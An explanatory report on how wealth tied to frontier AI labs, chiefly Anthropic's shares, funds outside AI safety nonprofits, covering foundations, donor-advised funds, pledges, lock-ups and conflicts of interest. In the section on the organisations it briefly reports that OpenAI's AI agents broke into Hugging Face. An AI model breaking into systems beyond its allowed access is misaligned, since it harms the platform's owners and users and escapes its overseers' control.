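# Financial ties between AI safety nonprofits and the wealth of frontier AI companies

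## Who pays for outside AI safety work, and why it is disputed

A few companies, usually called frontier labs, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside safety organisations, which no lab owns, research, test, report on or campaign about the risks of AI. Most are nonprofits, and many depend on donors who hold shares in the labs, either personally or through foundations. People disagree about how this affects the work, and in particular about whether a group can scrutinise a company properly when its donors have more to give each time the company's value rises.

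The sums at stake grew sharply on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL that week, put the company's value at $1.5 trillion and the shares its seven co-founders have promised to give away at $112 billion. For comparison, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014, including money for global health and animal welfare.

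### The organisations and their donors

Outside safety organisations do roughly five kinds of work. Redwood Research does technical research, mainly on ways to control AI models when nobody can be sure how they will behave. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a lab's models or checks its safety practices. Public First Action does policy work, pressing for legal safeguards on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supports reporting and publishes the news site Transformer. PauseAI US campaigns to halt the development of more powerful models. These kinds of work overlap. For example, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators after OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's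 funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

Outside AI safety work relies on donations partly because free research and campaigns bring in no revenue. Evaluators could charge the labs whose models they test, but they would then depend on those labs for income. METR told Transformer, for its article *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it has turned down other gifts to protect its impartiality. The same article notes that Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, accepts money from large labs, so the field has no general rule against doing so. Governments fund some safety work, mostly through their own institutes. The remaining source is private donors, few of whom give large amounts. In October 2025, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it held a large share of the field's philanthropic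 funding and asked other donors to contribute.

Money linked to the labs comes from three places:

- Early investors, such as the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, bought stakes when the labs were young and now give through foundations and similar bodies.
- Founders and employees hold shares in the lab they work for and can give away the shares or the proceeds.
- The labs themselves make grants, sign contracts and let outside groups use their models free of charge.

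Some of the best reporting on these ties comes from Transformer, a publication within the same funding network. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which it discloses in its articles.

### How shares become donations

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. Young technology companies pay their staff partly in equity. This equity usually vests, meaning employees earn it in instalments by staying. Someone who leaves halfway through a four-year schedule typically keeps about half.

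A valuation is an estimate of what a whole company is worth. Before a company lists on a stock market, its valuation is usually based on the price investors paid per share in the latest funding round, applied to all its shares. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Transformer, and $965 billion in May, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. When it listed in November, it was valued at about $1.5 trillion. Over those nine months, a 0.01% stake would have risen from $38 million to about $97 million and then about $150 million, ignoring new shares, which reduce existing holders' percentages. Exposure is the degree to which a donor's, foundation's or nonprofit's money rises and falls with a lab's value.

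Most of that wealth exists only on paper until its owners can sell their shares. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so the company may arrange a sale, as Anthropic did in February 2026, when it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion worth. A stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO), opens trading to the public, but insiders then face a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell or transfer most of their shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains that this is meant to stop insiders from selling large numbers of shares right after the listing. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages, and its seven co-founders wait longest. They may transfer up to 29% of their locked-up shares from around the spring of 2027, and generally the rest only late that year.

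Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that ordinary employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the company's first quarterly results. After that, most must commit in writing to the number, price and date of each sale well in advance. An employee with 10,000 vested shares, worth $830,000 at the listing price of $83, could have sold $83,000 worth on the first day. Many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL. Estimates of Anthropic-linked philanthropy published in November 2026 therefore mostly describe money that no charity has yet received.

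Donors can give shares in a lab without selling them first, and US tax law generally favours this because the donor avoids tax on the gain. The recipient can sell the shares at once, which ends its exposure to the lab's share price, or keep them, which means its future budget still depends on that price.

### Foundations, donor-advised funds and companies

Large donors rarely give money directly to a nonprofit. They usually put it into a legal vehicle first, and the type of vehicle determines how soon the money must reach a working charity and how much the public can find out about it.

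A private foundation is a charity usually funded by a single donor or family. It must spend a minimum each year, which the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* bases on 5% of the market value of its investment assets. A foundation with $1 billion in such assets must therefore spend roughly $50 million a year, and if it holds lab shares that double in price, the required spending rises too. The IRS guidance *Taxes on failure to distribute income* sets a 30% tax on any shortfall for each year it lasts, and a further 100% if the foundation does not make up the difference within 90 days of a notice. Foundations must also publish the names of the groups they fund, so an outsider can trace a grant from foundation to recipient, but may not be able to see where the foundation's own money is invested. Protos found that the latest tax filing of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz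 and his wife Cari Tuna, lists hundreds of public stocks by name but groups private holdings into generic categories.

A donor-advised fund is a charitable account inside a larger charity, called the sponsoring organisation. According to the IRS, the sponsor has legal control of the money once the donor has paid in, and the donor keeps only the privilege of advising where it goes and how to invest it. In practice, sponsors usually follow the advice. The donor gets the tax deduction immediately, but no law sets a date by which the money must leave the account. Payouts are high on average, at around 20% of assets a year according to Ohio State News' *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds*, but almost 40% of accounts pay out nothing in a given year. Sponsors report totals and do not have to report on each account, so outsiders cannot tell which accounts paid nothing.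 The Baker Institute's *Do Donor-Advised Funds Need More Regulation?* blames this gap for many of the disputes over these funds. A foundation may also count a transfer into a donor-advised fund towards its 5% payout requirement, even though the fund has no deadline for paying the money out.

Some groups try to keep lab money out. Tarbell, for example, does not currently accept personal donations from employees of frontier AI companies. But a charity that receives a grant from a donor-advised fund may have no sure way of knowing who first supplied the money, according to Ohio State News. A charity with a rule like Tarbell's can therefore apply it to such grants only if the donor or the fund's sponsor discloses the donor's name.

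Some donors manage their giving through a limited liability company (LLC), an ordinary form of business. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan set up the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative this way. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, it can make grants, hold investments and engage in politics without a foundation's limits and disclosure duties. A former IRS official told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the form gives its owners "absolute control and complete privacy". An LLC has no minimum payout, but donors generally get a tax deduction only when the company gives money to a charity, which is later than with a foundation.

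Some recipients can keep their donors private too. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), a type of US nonprofit that may lobby freely and need not name its donors. It has passed at least $5.5 million to political committees from donors it has not identified, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*. Its only publicly known donor is Anthropic, which gave $20 million and barred the money's use in federal elections.

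### Conflict of interest and independence

Suppose an accountant audits a brewery and owns $20,000 of its shares. She finds that the brewery has overstated its sales, and she knows that the share price will fall if she reports it. She has a conflict of interest, meaning that a secondary interest, such as money, could sway her judgement, whether or not it does. She has this conflict even if she reports the error in full, so accusing her of misconduct would take further evidence.

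Auditors distinguish between independence in fact, which means being free of influence, and independence in appearance, which means that a reasonable, informed outsider would see the auditor as free of it. An honest accountant who owns shares in a brewery she audits is independent in fact but not in appearance. A colleague who owns no shares but softens his reports for fear of losing the client appears independent but isn't. US rules forbid auditors to own shares in companies they audit, because outsiders can check whether an auditor owns shares but not whether the shares influence her judgment.

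The comparison fits AI safety imperfectly, because staff at an outside safety organisation may own no lab shares even though their donor, or their donor's donor, does. They are closer to an accountant whose salary comes from a big shareholder in the brewery, and a ban on owning shares would not cover that arrangement. The same problem arises with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026, which sets out how the company means to manage the risks of its models. The policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, has said that the company's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing, Transformer reports.

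### Two readings of the same money

Critics argue that a donor who holds shares in an AI lab loses money when the lab does, and so has a reason not to fund work that could hurt it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because it serves Anthropic's interests. Other critics do not assume bad faith. *ea as a moloch nobody chose*, an essay on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct giving to where it does the most good, argues that Anthropic's employees share information, friends, advisers and a financial interest, so their gifts will converge on similar groups without anyone planning it. That would be a selection effect, in which donors fund groups that already agree with them and the field changes even though no group changes its view. An influence effect would occur if a group said or studied something different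 because of who funds it.

Defenders think the critics have cause and effect backwards. In their shared-concern explanation, people who worried about AI early founded or invested in labs that promised caution, and gave to safety work for the same reason, so the overlap is no sign of bias. The dates lend this some support, since Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, was funding AI safety before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A spokesperson said Moskovitz and Tuna have also moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit from it. These points are good evidence against the suggestion that the donors want to enrich themselves. They are weaker evidence on whether a stake acquired later has since affected anyone's judgement, and a nonprofit that holds Anthropic shares still has a budget that depends on their value.

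### Three separate questions

The main dispute is over whether wealth that depends on the labs changes which outside safety organisations grow and what they say. Arguments about it often fail to separate whether a financial tie exists, whether it changes an organisation's conduct, and whether the public can trust its work.

In principle, records can show whether a financial tie exists. A direct grant from a lab is easy to establish once either side discloses it. It is harder to trace money from a shareholder through a foundation and a grantmaker to a nonprofit, and a donor-advised fund or an LLC can hide a link altogether. People can also disagree about how many intermediaries there can be before a tie stops mattering.

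It is harder to establish whether funding affects a group's conduct, because nobody can see what the group would have published with other donors. The evidence has to be indirect, such as how groups with different funders treat the same lab, or whether a group publishes findings that embarrass a company its donors own. Even good evidence of this kind would miss a selection effect, since every group could be candid while donors' choices determined which groups could afford to hire.

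An organisation can do honest work and still give outsiders too little reason to trust it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, discusses SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how well labs manage risk. SaferAI's primary funder, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. The article grants that the ratings look rigorous and that three downgrades suggest SaferAI is not simply being friendly, but it still objects to the funding arrangement and to the lack of a published conflict-of-interest policy. Readers who cannot repeat the tests have to rely on what they can see from outside, such as who pays, what the rules are and whether the methods are open to checking.

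## Early investors whose foundations fund AI safety

Two early investors in Anthropic, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, are also among the largest donors to outside safety organisations. Both give mainly through intermediaries that find and assess grants, so a nonprofit can depend on their money without dealing with either man. Outsiders can trace most of the grants but know much less about the two men's stakes in Anthropic, and therefore about how much future grants depend on its share price.

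### Moskovitz, Tuna and Good Ventures

Moskovitz made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook. In 2010 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. The next year he and his wife Cari Tuna launched their foundation, Good Ventures.

Good Ventures supplies the money, and a separate organisation, Coefficient Giving, finds most of the groups that receive it. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Transformer reports that it changed its name to distinguish itself from Good Ventures as it took on other donors. A grant usually starts with a Coefficient staff member, who investigates a group and makes the case for funding it. A typical grant then needs active sign-off from only one other person, according to Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Good Ventures can still decline to fund a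 grant, and sometimes does.

In 2017 Good Ventures granted OpenAI $30 million over three years on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. OpenAI was then a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so the donors stood to gain nothing financially. News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d'Asana est optimiste sur l'IA mais préoccupé par les risques* reports that Open Philanthropy said it wanted a part in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Holden Karnofsky, who had founded Open Philanthropy with the couple behind Good Ventures.

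When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario, who worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. Readers couldn't determine from the disclosure whether this conflict of interest affected the decision to make the grant.

The Amodeis left OpenAI in late 2020 and founded Anthropic with five colleagues. Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei, left OpenAI's board in 2021 and joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). Daniela Amodei held about 241 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which would be worth about $20 billion at the listing price of $83. She has promised to give away 80% of her equity.

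Alexander Berger runs Coefficient as chief executive, and none of this shows that Karnofsky has a say in its grants today. The marriage is more relevant to the funder's history, since Karnofsky helped build Coefficient and is now married to an Anthropic co-founder and works on the safety policy that outside reviewers are supposed to check.

Moskovitz's own money went into Anthropic in 2021, when he joined the company's first large funding round.

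### Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who co-founded Skype, led that round, a $124 million Series A. (A Series A is usually a young company's first sizeable investment from outside, and the lead investor normally negotiates the terms.)

Tallinn supports safety work largely through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money in rounds using a procedure called the S-Process. Several recommenders read the applications and estimate how much good each additional dollar would do for each group. Software then simulates the recommenders taking turns allocating money where, by their own estimates, it would do the most good, until their budgets run out. The donors review the result and decide how much to give. Tallinn can influence the outcome through the weight he gives each recommender and his final decision, but no single person ranks all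 the applicants.

Tallinn also has wealth outside Anthropic to give from. For each year from 2020 to 2024, he pledged to give at least the value of 20,000 ether, a cryptocurrency, at that year's lowest price. For 2024 that minimum was $42 million, and he reports making $51 million in grants. A fall in Anthropic's value would not have reduced that commitment. But the pledge has ended, and reliable figures for his Anthropic stake are hard to find, so it is unclear how much his giving now depends on Anthropic's value.

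Tallinn has at least once publicly taken a position against Anthropic's commercial interest. He co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and signed its open letter of March 2023, which called for all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause would have held up Anthropic too, although he risked little by signing if he expected the labs to ignore the letter, as they did.

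### How much of the field depends on these donors

Coefficient Giving has expanded its AI grants quickly. By mid-2023 it had made a little over $300 million in total, according to News 24. Coefficient says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

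Most of this money still comes from the couple behind Good Ventures. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a forum post by Coefficient staff, forecast about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures in 2026, plus further sums from dozens of other donors.

Coefficient's share of all AI safety giving can only be estimated roughly, because nobody keeps a complete count. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) put philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023, or about 20 times what donors gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety. Coefficient's $168 million would then be 22–37% of the total, and Tallinn's $51 million would be 7–11%.

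Both percentages could be well off. Coefficient's total may leave out its grants for AI policy, which would make its real share larger, while Tallinn's includes some grants for other causes. Some dollars may also be counted twice. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of the field's donors, warns that its rows overlap, for instance where Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The shares are also for 2024, and Coefficient's share in 2026 is higher if its giving has grown faster than other donors' since then.

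A funder with a third of the money can still decide whether a particular organisation exists. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far was $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. That is nearly as much as Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024. If Coefficient had refused, few other donors could have provided the money.

In its October 2025 post, Coefficient asked other donors to correct its "blind spots". As an example, it said it had been slow to act on its view that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, while a smaller fund was already paying for some of that research. It also wrote that some worthwhile groups, including certain conservative ones, may not suit Good Ventures. Many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. To stay within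 that limit, a group must raise about a dollar elsewhere for each dollar it takes from Good Ventures, so a new donor's gift can allow it to accept about the same amount from Good Ventures.

More donors would reduce the field's dependence on Good Ventures, but they would do less to spread out decisions if they all took the same advice. By October 2025, Coefficient's partnerships team was already advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety. Transformer argues that Anthropic employees' money can correct Coefficient's blind spots only if the employees don't hand their decisions to Coefficient. Berger said at a public discussion in July 2026 that he did not expect his organisation to play an overwhelmingly dominant role, KSL reports.

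### What the public knows about the Moskovitz stake

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025. Accounts differ on which one:

- A spokesperson for the couple called it an undisclosed nonprofit, according to KSL.
- Moskovitz wrote, as Protos quotes him, "Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit."
- Berger wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving.
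- Bass (2026), a Substack author whose post on X drew nearly 5 million views, claims that Good Ventures Foundation holds them.

These statements can all be true. "Our foundation" most naturally means Good Ventures, which is legally separate from Coefficient, and a spokesperson may have declined to name it. But the couple could also have used another charity they consider theirs. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing can't show which, because it does not list its private holdings by name, and a filing for any year before 2025 could not include the transfer.

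A later filing might show which nonprofit received the stake. A US private foundation must list its large donors in its annual return, which is public, and describe any shares they gave. If Good Ventures received the stake, its return for 2025 should list it. The public may never see an equivalent record if the couple chose a different kind of nonprofit.

Anthropic's listing prospectus is less likely to help. Financial Express took its figures for the co-founders from the prospectus's table of principal and selling stockholders. US rules require this table to list directors, top executives, anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and anyone selling in the offering. A nonprofit that held less than 1% and kept its shares would not normally have to be listed.

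The size of the stake is even less certain than its location. Forbes put it at $500 million in November 2025 and later said it was at most 0.8% of the company, according to Protos. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) also describes a $500 million stake. The stake is hard to value because Anthropic's valuation rose almost sixfold during 2025, from $61.5 billion in March to $183 billion in September and $350 billion in November, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025).

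If $500 million was the value of the shares when the couple gave them away, they gave about 0.8% of Anthropic, which matches Forbes' upper limit. If it was the value in November, they gave about 0.14%. At the $1.5 trillion listing, the larger stake would be worth $12 billion and the smaller one about $2 billion, ignoring any new shares issued in between.

Bass uses the top of this range, valuing the stake at more than $7.7 billion (0.8% of Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion), and says it makes up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Good Ventures' latest filing reports $10.1 billion in assets. If that sum includes no Anthropic shares, a $7.7 billion stake would be 43% of the enlarged total, and the smaller stake would be about 12%. The stake could be a majority in September 2026, when Bass wrote, only if it was close to Forbes' maximum and the filing already included part of it.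 His claim is possible, but the published figures don't establish it.

### Why giving the shares away leaves exposure

A donor who gives shares to a charity cannot take them back, and US law bars private foundations from spending money for their donors' private benefit. So if the donated Anthropic shares rise in value, the nonprofit has more to grant, but Moskovitz and Tuna do not become richer.

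A hypothetical example shows how large this effect can become. A foundation holds $10 billion in ordinary investments and 0.5% of a lab, and it doesn't buy or sell anything while the lab's value rises. The last column applies the 5% payout rule for private foundations.

| Value of the lab | Value of the 0.5% stake | Stake as a share of all assets | Minimum yearly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $61.5 billion | $0.3 billion | 3% | $515 million |
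| $350 billion | $1.75 billion | 15% | $588 million |
| $965 billion | $4.8 billion | 33% | $741 million |
| $1.5 trillion | $7.5 billion | 43% | $875 million |

The first three valuations are Anthropic's from March 2025, November 2025 and May 2026, and the fourth is its value at the listing. *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation* (Nolan, 2026) reports the May 2026 figure. In about 20 months, without making any investment decisions, the foundation has gone from being barely affected by Anthropic's share price to depending on it heavily.

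A fall in the share price reduces the foundation's total assets by the percentage fall multiplied by the stake's share of those assets. If the price halved from its level in the last row, the foundation would lose 50% of 43%, or 21%, of its assets, which would drop from $17.5 billion to $13.75 billion. Its minimum annual spending would drop by nearly $190 million, which is more than Coefficient committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. At the March 2025 valuation, the same fall would have cost the foundation 1.5% of its assets.

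A foundation can reduce its exposure by selling shares. If this one sold half its stake at the peak price and bought ordinary investments, a halving of the lab's price would reduce its assets by 11% instead of 21%. A lock-up may delay the sale, but tax gives the foundation little reason to wait, since a US private foundation pays only 1.39% on its investment gains. A foundation that keeps its shares for years after they become easy to sell has therefore chosen to stay exposed.

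Moskovitz has made concentrated investments for charity before. News 24 reported that by June 2023 he owned more than 51% of Asana, the software company he co-founded, and considered buying more shares the best way to invest in support of his philanthropy. In a strategy known as mission hedging, a foundation that fears a technology buys shares in the companies developing it. The foundation then has the most to spend if the technology advances quickly, which is when it expects its grants to matter most.

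Bass sees the same link between Anthropic's value and safety budgets as a trap. He argues that organisations funded this way depend on Anthropic's success and so cannot assess it honestly. This would only happen if the people deciding what to fund or publish cared enough about the size of the endowment for it to affect their judgement. Even idealistic people might, since someone who wants the money to go to malaria prevention or safety research has a reason to want more of it, even with no personal gain. But a donor who believes advanced AI could kill billions of people would presumably accept a much smaller foundation to lower that risk.

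Coefficient Giving wrote in 2026 that staff time, more than money, is the main limit on its impact, and that it turns down good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. If staff time is the limit, losing a fifth of the endowment would hurt less in the short run than the arithmetic implies. Money may become the limit later, because $1 billion a year for AI safety is about 10% of Good Ventures' reported assets. That is twice the legal minimum for a private foundation, before counting any spending on global health or animal welfare, and Good Ventures could not sustain it indefinitely unless its investments grew quickly.

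Coefficient's AI grants grew as Anthropic's value rose, but that does not show that one caused the other. Coefficient says it increased its grants because it believes very powerful AI may arrive within a few years and because it wants to prepare grantees for a possible wave of new donations. It bases its AI forecast partly on the rapid growth of frontier labs' revenue. The labs' success could therefore have led Coefficient to give more by changing its forecast, even if Good Ventures held no shares.

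### What happened when FTX collapsed

AI safety organisations have already lost a major donor that held a stake in Anthropic. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested $500 million in Anthropic. Its charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, promised grants to AI safety and other causes through its Future Fund. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

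FTX's stake in Anthropic did not cause its bankruptcy. The stake was one of FTX's better investments, and in 2024 the bankruptcy estate sold shares for $884 million to help repay customers, according to Mathews and Goldman. That sale covered about two-thirds of the holding, and the estate sold the rest within months. FTX's creditors and the charities it had promised to support received none of the shares' later gains.

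Some of those charities also had to return money. Under US bankruptcy law, an estate can often recover gifts that an insolvent company made shortly before it failed, because the company got nothing of equal value for them. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, agreed to return about $27 million. Other groups had hired staff or made plans expecting grants that never arrived.

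If Anthropic's shares fell, a charity could keep what it had already received but might not get its next grant. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, told Transformer that even if the AI industry collapsed, nobody would claw back gifts of equity that employees had earned legitimately. The same reasoning applies to shares that Moskovitz or Tallinn bought with their own money.

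Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. This is difficult for AI safety groups when a single funder expects to commit more than $1 billion to the field in a year. A group can hold enough cash to survive a missed grant or ask for several years' funding in advance, but it cannot easily find a second donor of that size.

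## Anthropic's founders and employees as donors

Anthropic's founders and staff are the donors most likely to match Good Ventures in size. The seven co-founders have promised to give away about $112 billion, valued at the listing price of $83 a share. Employees have pledged perhaps $20 billion, which would lead the company to give about $46 billion more. Little of this money has reached a working charity. The founders can still withdraw their promises, but employees cannot take back shares they have already transferred to a charity.

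### The founders' promise

In a January 2026 essay about the risks of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that all the co-founders had pledged to donate "80% of our wealth", NDTV reports. The listing prospectus describes the pledge slightly more narrowly, as 80% of each founder's personal equity in Anthropic, according to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. The difference could matter for shares that founders have already sold, because it is unclear whether the prospectus wording covers the proceeds. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sold some shares at $25.91 in a company-run sale in April 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*.

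The seven founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, and 80% of those, or 1.35 billion, are worth the $112 billion figure at $83 each. Their stakes are nearly equal. Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares* lists holdings for six of them, ranging from Dario Amodei's 240.6 million shares to Tom Brown's 244 million. Each founder's pledge is therefore worth around $16 billion.

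Transformer put the value of the founders' promise at $37.8 billion in March, using Anthropic's February valuation. Sataua put it at $79.4 billion in October, using the price from the May funding round. Almost all of the increase came from the higher share price, as the founders did not promise a larger fraction in between.

The founders have no legal obligation to keep their pledges. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. They could give directly to working charities or use private foundations, donor-advised funds or other vehicles. A founder could therefore keep the promise in full by moving $16 billion of shares into a family foundation, which would have to spend only about $800 million a year, or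 into a donor-advised fund, which would have no minimum.

The founders could give the shares away without losing control of Anthropic. A company they jointly own, the Founder LLC, holds a single special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Sataua explains that each founder remains a member of the LLC as long as they keep at least 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the board, and its trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic.

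A founder who gave away 80% would keep roughly $4 billion of Anthropic shares and the same say in running the company. Dario Amodei also votes the Anthropic shares that two charities own, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### From an employee's shares to a nonprofit's grant

Employees give through Anthropic's donation match, in which the company adds its own shares to those an employee gives to charity. About half the staff take part. A pledge becomes a grant in six steps, which can be illustrated with a hypothetical employee who joined in 2023 and owns 10,000 vested shares.

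1. **Pledge.** She promises 2,500 of her shares to charity. At this point she still owns them. Employees can donate only vested shares, so a pledge of unvested ones depends on the employee staying at Anthropic.
2. **Transfer.** She moves the shares into a donor-advised fund. Anthropic works with sponsors such as Daffy, which offers these accounts online. She cannot take the shares back after this.
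3. **Match.** Anthropic adds three shares for each one she gave, or 7,500, so the account holds 10,000. An employee whose offer letter came on or after 17 May 2024 would get one matching share for each share given, and the account would hold 5,000.
4. **Lock-up.** Most holders must wait up to 180 days after the listing before they can sell, which runs to about the middle of May 2027. The wait could end sooner, after Anthropic's results for the first quarter. A charity that receives locked-up shares usually has to accept the same restriction.
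5. **Sale.** The sponsor sells the shares at whatever price the market then offers. Her account would receive $830,000 at $83 a share but $500,000 at $50.
6. **Grant.** She recommends a nonprofit, the sponsor checks that it qualifies and the money goes out. No law sets a deadline for this step.

The matching shares are Class N shares, which have no vote on most matters. They generally convert into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A charity can therefore sell them like any other shares once the lock-up ends.

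Transferring the shares binds the employee and also creates an obligation for Anthropic. Employees donated shares in August 2026, and Anthropic recorded a $2 billion expense for the match that quarter. It delivered about 28 million Class N shares in October. Protos divided the expense by the number of shares delivered and calculated that the board then valued a share at about $71.43. It is less clear how firmly a pledge binds an employee who has not yet transferred the shares.

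The August donations are the best public evidence that the programme has produced more than promises. The 28 million matching shares imply that employees themselves gave between about 9 million shares, if every donor qualified for three matching shares for each share they gave, and 28 million, if every donor qualified for only one. Their own gifts were therefore worth between roughly $0.7 billion and $2 billion. The donors have given that money away, but it may stay in donor-advised funds for years before a nonprofit receives it.

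Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the match. Weinberg describes it as a non-cash expense in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*. The company issues new shares instead of spending money, so the other shareholders each own a slightly smaller percentage of it.

### How much employees have pledged

In the most widely repeated figures, the technology news site TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and Anthropic would add about $53 billion in matches, Canelakes reports. The estimate is based on a price of $95 a share, roughly where the stock traded early on its first day, which works out to about 242 million pledged shares and 558 million matching ones.

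Those two numbers also determine how the pledges divide between longer-serving and newer staff. Let *x* be the number of pledged shares, in millions, that earn three matching shares each, and *y* the number that earn one:

- *x* + *y* = 242
- 3*x* + *y* = 558

Subtracting the top line from the bottom one gives 2*x* = 316, so *x* is 158 and *y* is 84. Longer-serving staff therefore pledged about 65% of the employees' shares. Each of those shares is matched by three more, so this group's pledges account for 474 million of the matching shares, about 85% of the total.

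The estimate of employee pledges depends heavily on this split. If all 558 million matching shares came at three to one, employees would have pledged 186 million shares, worth about $18 billion at $95 each. If they all came at one to one, employees would have pledged as much as the company, $53 billion. The total for matching shares depends less on the split, because calculating it requires no assumption about who earned which rate.

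Anthropic has about 5,300 employees. If half of them made all the pledges, the average participant promised about 91,000 shares, worth around $7.6 million at the listing price. Some pledges may also come from former employees. Few participants are likely to be near that average, because people who joined early received shares when each was worth a small fraction of its present price, so a few hundred people could control most of the money.

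The 28 million shares that Anthropic delivered in October are about 5% of the 558 million it would owe if employees carried out every pledge. Earlier rounds of donations may have taken place, so the percentage completed could be higher.

### What a change in the share price does to the total

Anthropic, its founders and its employees have all promised shares, so the value of every promise depends on Anthropic's share price. The table shows what the share counts above would be worth at several prices.

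| Share price | Employee pledges | Company match | Founders' pledges | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50 (half the listing price) | $10 billion | $23 billion | $56 billion | $89 billion |
| $83 (listing price) | $20 billion | $46 billion | $112 billion | $179 billion |
| $87.64 (close on 23 November 2026) | $21 billion | $49 billion | $118 billion | $189 billion |
| $95 (TechCrunch's price) | $23 billion | $53 billion | $128 billion | $204 billion |
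| $111.50 (first trade on 19 November) | $27 billion | $62 billion | $151 billion | $240 billion |

Figures are rounded, so some rows do not add up exactly. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by about $2.2 billion. Between the first trade on a Thursday and the close on the following Monday, the promised gifts lost about $51 billion in value, roughly six times what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014.

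TechCrunch's own headline total of $156 billion leaves out the founders' pledges, because they are so uncertain, and includes the Public Benefit Fund, a company-owned fund that received 5% of Anthropic's shares. Articles that quote $112 billion, $156 billion or a sum of the two are therefore describing different promises, valued at different share prices.

The share price when a donor sells matters more to a nonprofit's budget than the price at the listing. If the price fell before they sold, many of the nonprofit's donors could become poorer at the same time because they hold the same stock.

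### Whether and when the money will arrive

Technology founders have made large philanthropic promises before. Benjamin Soskis of the Urban Institute told the Associated Press that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", KSL reports. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy and deciding takes time, but he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually. The philosopher Leif Wenar, a critic of effective altruism, also thinks employees will mostly keep their promises. Émile Torres, another critic, points to "value drift", in which people's commitments fade as their lives change.

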